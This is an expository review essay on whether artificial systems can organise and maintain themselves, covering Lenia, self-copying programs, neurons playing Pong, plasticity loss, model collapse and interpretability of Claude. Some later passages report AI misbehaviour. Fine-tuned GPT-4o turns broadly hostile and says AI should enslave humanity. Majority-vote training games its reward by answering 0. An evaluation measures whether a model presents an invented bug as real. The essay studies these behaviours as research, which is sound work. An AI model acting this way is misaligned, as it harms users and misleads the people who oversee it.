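The search for new positions helps because gradient descent alone easily gets stuck. A small change to a rule can make a pattern vanish or spread across the whole grid, so it is easier to improve a pattern that already moves a short way than to start with a distant target. The obstacles destroy any living matter they touch, and a pattern can detect them only through this damage to its shape.

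Ten runs of this search saved 1,600 rules, and 486 of them produced moving patterns that held together. Of these, 261 survived more than 95% of their obstacle tests, which lasted 2,000 steps, 40 times longer than a training run. A random search with the same number of simulations tried 117,000 rules and found only 30 that produced moving patterns. When Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of training, the patterns were less robust, much as the simulated lizards repair themselves less well without damage training.

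The patterns also survived conditions absent from training, including random update times, moderate noise and changes of size. Two patterns in the same grid could meet without merging, and some collisions produced a third. But fast-moving obstacles often destroyed the patterns, and many starting shapes never formed one.

The published version (2025) defines a system as having "sensorimotor agency" if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual and behaves in a coordinated way towards its surroundings. By this definition, gradient descent helped to produce agents from a grid that had none. The objective specified where the pattern should end up and encouraged it to stay compact, but did not specify how it should recover from a collision. This is more self-organisation than the lizard showed, although people also chose the obstacles and the filters that discarded rules whose patterns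 vanished or exploded.

Survival is easier in Lenia than it is for organisms, because Lenia's rule can create new matter from nothing. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food or a fixed total amount of matter. A pattern would then have to obtain what it needs to rebuild itself.

### Programs that copy themselves without an objective

Self-organisation doesn't require an objective. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The main programming language has ten instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. Most bytes are not instructions and do nothing.

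In each round, called an epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte program. It runs this program, which can overwrite any part of itself, then cuts it in half and puts both halves back. There is no loss or reward, and no score for programs that copy themselves.

In 40% of runs, programs that copy themselves took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. When such a program *S* meets another program *F*, it writes itself over *F*:

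*S* + *F* → 2*S*

Each copy can then do the same to another program, so the copies can multiply very quickly. A lone copier is still vulnerable, because half the time it is second in its pair, and the first program may overwrite it before it runs.

The researchers tested whether a copier had been in the soup by chance from the start. They ran 1,000 random soups for only 128 epochs, and copiers took over in three. When they added one handwritten copier at the start, copiers took over in 22% of soups in the same time. If the 40% of long runs in which copiers took over had all begun with a copier equally good at spreading, we would expect about 88 early takeovers in 1,000 soups, not three. Random mutation was not necessary, since copiers appeared about as often without it. They arose mostly from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

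The results depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every soup changed within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, copiers never appeared on their own, even after billions of program runs. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long, but a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier produced none either. Copiers added by hand did spread in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so the difficulty was in producing the first one.

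These programs avoid one limit of the lizard and the Lenia patterns. A copier's code directs the process that produces the next copy's code, so the rule is part of what the system makes. But an individual copier doesn't repair itself. The population lasts because intact copies can write over broken ones. The program that carries out the instructions also stays fixed. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* instead builds in copying and mutation from the start, so it is better suited to studying how copies diversify than how copying begins.

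*Computational Life* shows that lasting organisation can arise without training towards a goal. It also suggests why training doesn't usually produce it. The self-copying programs spread because copying was possible and nothing else determined which programs survived. In ordinary training, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so training reinforces self-copying or self-preservation only if it lowers the loss.

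### Neurons that play Pong

In experiments with living neurons, the cells already maintain themselves, and researchers supply the prediction error. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected neurons in a dish to a simplified version of the video game Pong.

*Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, describes cultures of about a million cells each, from the brains of embryonic rodents or from human stem cells. The cells grew on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses in one region signalled the ball's position, and activity in another region moved the paddle.

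The feedback was based on the free energy principle, which implies that neurons should change their activity to make their input more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a short burst of regular pulses. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random times and places, and the game restarted. If neurons do reduce surprise, they should learn to hit the ball without a reward.

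Kagan and colleagues compared these cultures with dishes without cells, simulated players, and cultures that received no information about the game. In further experiments, they replaced the feedback with silence or let the game continue without any response to a miss. Cultures with full feedback had longer rallies after the first five minutes of play than during them, and the controls did not show the same learning. The cultures with full feedback played better than chance but still missed the ball often.

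This is evidence that structured feedback can reorganise a living network's activity, but weaker evidence that predictability was the reason, because the random pulses also lasted much longer than the regular ones. The neurons may have been responding to the amount of stimulation. An experiment could test this by giving equally long and strong feedback after hits and misses and varying only how predictable it was.

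The published criticism focused on the wording. Fuat Balcı and colleagues argued in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023) that the results did not justify the words "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan and colleagues defended their use of "sentience", which they had defined narrowly as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Many readers would take the word to mean that the neurons feel something, which the experiment did not test. The dispute doesn't affect the measurements of play.

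Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues later compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (2024). Given the same amount of experience of the game, the cultures generally improved more than the algorithms. Such algorithms can play Pong extremely well with much more practice, so the comparison is about how quickly each system learns. A fair comparison is also difficult because living neurons have evolved ways of changing their connections, while the artificial networks start with random weights.

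### Predicting how a culture will learn

The free energy principle should also predict how a culture's connections change. Takuya Isomura and colleagues have tested this with a simpler task, in which neurons receive a mixture of two hidden signals and cannot affect the input they receive next.

The cultures sit on 32 stimulating electrodes in two groups of 16. Each electrode in the first group follows the first signal 75% of the time and the second signal 25% of the time, and the second group does the reverse. If only the first signal is on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and four in the second send a pulse. No single electrode reliably indicates which signal is on, but a neuron can distinguish the signals by combining input from many electrodes.

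An early experiment, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, found that neurons came to respond mainly to one signal or the other. The learning followed a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

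These studies described learning after it had happened. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) predicted how a culture would learn. They used its early responses to estimate its implicit model of the two signals, then calculated how its connections should change if learning reduced free energy. The later recordings broadly matched these predictions.

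The researchers also used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable. In their model, excitability represents the neurons' estimate of how likely each signal is before any pulses arrive, so changing it should lead to wrong conclusions, just as a submarine crew that greatly overestimates how common rocks are would misread its sonar. As predicted, the drugs disrupted the neurons' ability to separate the signals.

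A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference. The evidence answers one complaint about the free energy principle, that it can only redescribe what a system has already done. But to get predictions, the researchers had to add a specific model of neurons and their connections. That model can be written either as a network with Hebbian plasticity or as a system that reduces free energy, so its success doesn't show that the free energy description is better.

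In both sets of experiments, the neurons' connections organised themselves around the input, much as an artificial network's weights do in training. But the cells were already maintaining themselves before the first pulse, repairing their membranes and replacing their proteins using nutrients and warmth that the laboratory supplied. Each culture received the same nutrients however many balls it missed. To test whether reducing prediction error can help a system maintain itself, researchers would have to make its supplies depend on how well it predicts.

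## What happens when training continues or the outside signal is removed

Neurons in a dish maintain themselves whether or not they are learning, but artificial networks have no such process. Researchers have tested whether the networks' organisation lasts anyway by repeatedly changing the task while keeping the outside objective, by training models on their own output, and by rewarding models for producing answers that agree with one another.

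### Networks that gradually stop learning

Most networks train once and then stay fixed. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training continues. They trained the same network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object picked at random from 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

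The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which can only multiply and add. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network gets worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones.

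Agents trained for reward can also get worse as training continues. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard algorithm, the robot did worse and worse after the first change. When the friction never changed, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so its training data can keep changing even if its environment doesn't.

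In both cases, training measured only how well the network did its current task. The simulated lizards that fell apart after growing had a similar problem.

### Units that gradient descent cannot revive

The decline happens partly because some units stop working. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and scrambled the pixels in a new way for each of 800 tasks. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units died, meaning they output zero for every image in a sample of 2,000.

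Suppose a unit has weights of −1 and −2 and receives two pixels with brightness 0.3 and 0.6. Their weighted sum is −1.5, so the unit outputs zero. If the first weight rises to −0.9, the sum is −1.47 and the output is still zero. The loss stays the same, so its slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weight. Since brightness is never negative, the same thing happens for every image.

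Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that duplicated units are a similar trap. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same correction, so they stay identical and do the work of one unit. In simple networks, a single training step with noise about 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers, which process images, also left the trap but stayed close to it.

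Joudaki and colleagues argue that good learning can lead a network into these traps. Compressing its features into a few patterns helps it handle new examples of the current task but leaves less variety for learning the next one.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In a simplified network, each step of gradient descent multiplies each component of the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly that component responds to changes in the weights. With η = 0.1, a component with λ = 1 shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size in 50 steps, but one with λ = 0.01 shrinks only to 95%. As the network goes through more tasks, more of the λ values fall close to zero, until the network can't learn a new task in the time available.

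### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, then averages the result over recent steps. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while a dead unit scores 0.

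The program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while so it has time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

Even this slow turnover kept the networks learning on the ImageNet tasks. It also worked when the researchers added five new image classes at a time until there were 100. A standard network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and continual backpropagation removed the gap.

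Later results are mixed. Prakash and colleagues found that the method worked in three settings but failed on their version of the 100-class test. Penalising large weights and rewarding variety in the units' activity worked well in all four. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that resets generally didn't improve on a standard agent in simulated-robot tasks, and suggests that keeping what the agent had learned was the harder problem in those tasks.

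Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* that resets barely helped vision transformers over a series of 200 tasks. Methods that controlled the size or direction of each update worked better. The researchers suggest that resets do so little because attention layers and the layers between them depend on one another. If they are right, mutual dependence can make a network harder to repair, since resetting units in one layer doesn't restore what the other layers have lost.

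### Larger models and slower change

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) examines whether large language models have this problem too. The researchers trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and then repeated the cycle. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

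At first, practice on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model started to get worse at it, although the effect was fairly small. The researchers estimate that the decline starts at task number

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is well beyond the sizes they tested.

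No single internal measurement explained the decline. In a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But a model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

Sudden changes of task seem to worsen the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept their plasticity much longer when one task blended slowly into the next. They argue that gradual change is more realistic, since "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while people still used it to mean "ill". But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity decline in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so gradual change may only delay the problem.

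### Whether a reset rule counts as self-maintenance

Continual backpropagation replaces the parts of a network that no longer work while the whole keeps functioning, much as a cell replaces its proteins. If we count the training program as part of the system, the system arguably maintains itself in the broad sense, because it preserves its own ability to learn.

The network doesn't have closure of constraints, though, because its units depend on a reset rule that doesn't depend on them. If someone deleted the rule, units would start to die again and nothing in the network would restore the rule. This would be true even if no human had written it.

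The rule also doesn't restore the lost unit. The replacement starts with random weights, and gradient descent trains it to do whatever reduces the current loss. So the network can still develop new organisation, but what it has already developed may change.

Training might be able to produce something closer to self-repair. Researchers could let a network's own activity determine which units to replace, and train it on how well it learns later tasks. Erasing parts of the simulated lizards during training taught them to regrow in a similar way. The network would then learn when repairs are needed, but an outside program would still have to carry them out.

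### Training a model on its own output

The networks in all of these experiments still received fresh data from outside. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models in which each generation learns from the output of the one before. They call the resulting decline model collapse.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to explain the basic problem. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then makes a new die whose probabilities match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. Any number that didn't come up has zero probability on the new die, so it can never come back. After enough repetitions, only one number will be left.

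The same thing happens to a bell curve when a program draws ten numbers from it, estimates the mean and variance from them, draws the next ten from the fitted curve, and repeats. The usual estimate of the variance is correct on average, but the errors multiply from one generation to the next. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value, even though 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1.

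With ten numbers per generation, the variance typically shrinks by about 11% each generation, leaving only about 0.3% after 50. With 100 numbers, it shrinks by about 1% each generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size the variance eventually goes to zero. The mean also drifts, because nothing returns it to its starting value.

The bell curve's variance eventually disappears even though its average change in each generation is zero. Similarly, Spisak and Friston's attractor network changed very little when it ran without input, but a longer run might have erased its attractors.

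Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models repeated themselves a lot, but repetition wasn't the cause of the collapse, because penalising it made later generations do even worse.

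### What real data supplies

In this experiment, performance declined only slightly when the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

*Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI-generated language spreads through society, describes a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. It also describes work by Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that quality or diversity declines if a generation of models doesn't get enough fresh real data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, however, warns that even a very small share of generated data can be harmful.

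In the die example, keeping the original rolls in the data helps because every number that came up in them keeps a probability above zero, however many new rolls are added. Larger samples also help. If the bell-curve program started with ten numbers and doubled the sample each time, the variance would typically level off at about 80% of its original value.

Needing real data doesn't in itself rule out a model being self-sustaining, since cells need food. But a cell's own machinery can turn food into new parts without instructions from the food, whereas real data has to replace information that the model has lost, such as the fact that a rare word exists.

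Cells also lose information when they copy their DNA incorrectly. They can fix many of these errors because DNA has two matching strands, so one can be used to repair the other. A model that learns only from its own latest samples has no such reference. It needs one only while it is training, because its weights don't change after training stops.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other researchers keep the human-written questions but remove the correct answers. The training signal then comes from how consistent the model's answers are with one another, or how confident the model is in them.

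In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) search for labels that predict one another. The model labels every example in a set. A program then divides the examples into groups, trains the model on the labels of all but one group, and uses it to relabel the group left out. It does this for each group in turn and then repeats the process. It also removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled correct.

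*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have performed as well as training on correct labels. It describes them all as ways of increasing coherence, which it defines as the joint probability the model assigns to its own behaviour across contexts.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that rewards a model's confidence. It generates several answers to a question and reinforces those with the highest "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. With only two possible tokens, the score would be 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. The score doesn't depend on which token is correct, so the reward is useful only if the model tends to be more confident when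 it is right.

Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, train a model by majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward. If the model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and the reward will usually reinforce the mistake.

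### When a model agrees on the wrong answer

Shafayat and colleagues expect the method to keep working as long as the vote is more accurate than a single attempt. But training tends to remove this advantage by making the attempts agree, and a vote among identical answers is no more accurate than a single attempt. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

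A model can also learn to give the same answer whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 training steps, it answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sugar in water and one about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct answers (68.4 grams and τ₀/*k*), but all of its attempts ended in 0, so they matched the majority and earned the full reward.

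This seems to happen in more than one model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that majority-vote training led to a sharp decline in three Qwen models, while a variant that used two views of each question was more stable. As in model collapse, the range of answers narrows and no outside signal widens it again. But here the reward directly favours less variety, whereas model collapse happens by chance.

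### How far this tests training for coherence first

Training on internal agreement is the closest thing so far to a test of Vieira and Gabora's proposal to aim for coherence directly, but it differs in two ways. It measures whether a model's answers agree, which is weak evidence about whether its internal representations help to produce one another. It also starts with a model that has already learned to predict a huge amount of human text.

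The model's earlier training on text matters a lot. If Wen and colleagues' program had swapped every "true" label with "false", the labels might have predicted one another just as well, and only what the model had learned from text would have favoured the correct version. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes a similar point more formally. It treats the pretrained model as the source of the assumptions that make coherence useful, so it describes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels.

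To test coherence first, researchers would have to start with random weights. If they rewarded only agreement between answers, the network could get the maximum reward by answering 0 to everything, without learning anything about the world. Vieira and Gabora's objective also rewards a large RAF set, but even an untrained transformer seems to contain one by their definition, so a network that always answered 0 could still score well.

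A broader measure of coherence would catch some of these failures. Qwen's final answers contradicted its working, so a reward that compared the two would have penalised them. However, a model could avoid the penalty by producing working that also led to 0. Sheppard and colleagues' method of rewarding regular internal activity is less vulnerable, because their networks also had to keep doing the original task.

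## Internal organisation observed in large language models

Rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other works only because the model has already learned a great deal from human text. Several research groups have studied the internal organisation that this earlier training produces in large models, and how its parts affect one another.

### A shared workspace in Claude

According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of human consciousness, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a similar structure in Claude, the company's language model. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

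The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a token's list of numbers at one layer would affect the score of each word the model might produce, now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts, which cancels effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose the list had only two numbers and there were only two prompts. Raising the first number by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score for "spider" in one prompt and 0.4 in the other, so the average slope is 3. Raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.5 in one prompt and subtracts 0.5 in the other, so the average slope is 0. A token with the list (2, 1) then has a "spider" score of 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6.

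The lens gives each word a direction, here (3, 0) for "spider". Activity that combines a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, belongs to the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

The lens detects concepts that the model might put into words, but these concepts also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. On a set of 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

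The model can also use one concept in many later operations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap.

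One experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. It used unspoken concepts located by a different method, each split into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the J-space was held fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials, so the remainder acts mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is good evidence that one part of the model's activity constrains another.

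Routine processing depends much less on the J-space. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging a text's sentiment.

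Concepts in the J-space also displace one another. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens could detect only about six at a time, and earlier words dropped out. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

In another test, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the numbers that represent two countries. In the early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activity for one country or the other, much as an attractor network settles on one stored pattern.

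Nobody designed this structure, and it didn't need reward training, since it was also present in the version of Claude that had learned only to predict text. Neel Nanda reports replicating the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar division between early and late layers in a smaller Qwen model that also processes images.

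Some of the J-space's properties may come from the way the lens selects directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it ranks a direction by

average effect × consistency across later tokens × consistency across contexts

where each consistency is between 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1, while one with an effect of 2 and consistencies of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 1.62. It is therefore unsurprising that what the lens finds is long-lasting and influential. But this doesn't explain why swapping a concept changes what the model reports and leaves its routine predictions alone, which is the better evidence for a workspace.

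### What the workspace lacks

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, consider the finding a landmark. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they also list differences from the human workspace. The brain's workspace depends on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Claude also has no body that can produce pleasure or pain.

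In an early draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. The test with mixed countries partly answers this objection, but they still think it is unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of the human workspace.

Two other differences are more directly relevant to self-maintenance. First, loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active without input, while a transformer mostly reacts to what it receives. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a transformer's many layers, and the return of each written token as input, may partly substitute for these loops. Second, Claude has no lasting memory of events, because its weights stay fixed.

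Claude's weights shape its J-space, but the J-space never changes the weights, so the two don't form a closed set of constraints. This fits Vieira and Gabora's description of language models as having only static closure. In a person, by contrast, what enters the workspace can change the brain's connections, which then affect what enters it later.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Another way to test whether a model's traits depend on one another is to change one and see whether the others change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) did this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws.

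According to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026), the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The rate depends heavily on the questions and was 6% on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

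*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training a model on examples of insecure code also changes its behaviour on other subjects. The first is that the examples are evidence about what kind of author would write them, and training shifts the model towards imitating that author on every subject. The second is that the weights that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect other behaviour.

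Nadaf gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, describing the speaker as dangerously reckless the first time and as careful the second. Since the answers were identical, any differences in the model's activity had to come from the description. The patterns of difference in four subject areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random patterns. The model therefore seems to have had a general representation of recklessness before any harmful fine-tuning.

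Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This supports the first explanation, but the evidence has gaps. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other behaviour. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers no more often than those trained on the educational version. All the results come from one model.

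Other work also suggests that fine-tuning draws on existing structure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful data and found that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were in the same places in every model.

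The size of the effect is less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended strongly on superficial features of the training data. The quick recovery that earlier studies had reported after training on a little good data mostly disappeared when they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad effects is still contested, and cites evidence that measured rates change a lot with the judge and the threshold.

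Training can also improve a model's behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it on uninterrupted tasks. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while removing them from the original model made no difference. The model's behaviour on uninterrupted tasks therefore depended on some of the same internal parts as the reflections it would write if asked.

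These experiments show that a model's traits are linked, but they don't suggest that its character maintains itself. A self-maintaining character should resist training towards different behaviour, but fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to change its answers on unrelated subjects.

After Nadaf edited a finished model's weights to remove the misaligned pattern, about 97% of the pattern's activity re-formed. The remaining weights recomputed it from the input, much as other layers compensate for a missing one. This result looks more like self-repair, although the edited weights did not change.

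### Consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for organisation in what models choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which the value of each outcome varies around an average. The chance that a language model picks *x* over *y* is

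P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² is its variance and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84%.

Larger and more capable models fitted this formula better and were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

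Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that apparent preferences like these can come from the way researchers ask. They found that models' answers often changed with the format of a question. Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it would have answered neutrally if allowed.

A perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes does not show that a model's preferences support or constrain one another. A model that always chose the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would never contradict itself, even if the options were presented in a different order.

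In a small experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested what happens when a model acts against its preferences. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it had rejected. The lens detected a strong "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, and it never returned to its original choice. When the researchers instead started its answer with a factual error or an opinion that clearly didn't fit someone else's views, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case.

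Claude can restore some things after a disturbance, but it did not restore its preferences in this test. The "BUT" shows that the model's activity reflected the conflict, and there would have been little sign of this without the lens.

### Models left without a task

If a model had an internal organisation that it tended to preserve, this might show in its behaviour when nobody had given it a task. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), a report on tests before the model's release, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 with few or no instructions. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language, and some ended in emojis or blank messages. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In another set of tests, about 13% of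 conversations reached it within 50 turns even though the model had a task.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave agents a lasting memory and a program that kept feeding their output back to them, but no task. In 18 runs with six models from four companies, the agents either carried out projects over many cycles, investigated their own thought processes, or developed theories about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

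Simple probabilities can explain why conversations repeatedly end on the same topic. Suppose each reply has a 20% chance of turning a conversation to consciousness if it is about something else, and a 1% chance of turning it away if it is already about consciousness. After 30 replies, about 95% of conversations will be about consciousness. These chances can come entirely from the model's fixed weights and the text so far.

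Each spiritual message also becomes input that makes another one more likely, which creates a feedback loop. If such a conversation returned to its theme after an unrelated message, we could call the pattern of text self-maintaining in a weak sense. However, if someone deletes the conversation and starts a new one, it will probably reach the same end state because the weights are the same, so the end state can recur without any conversation preserving it. A conversation that ends in blank messages also hardly seems to be maintaining itself.

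Szeider's agents are slightly better suited to a test for self-maintenance, because their notes last from one cycle to the next. A researcher could corrupt some of the notes and see whether the agent detects the damage and rebuilds them. Even if it did, it would be maintaining only its notes.

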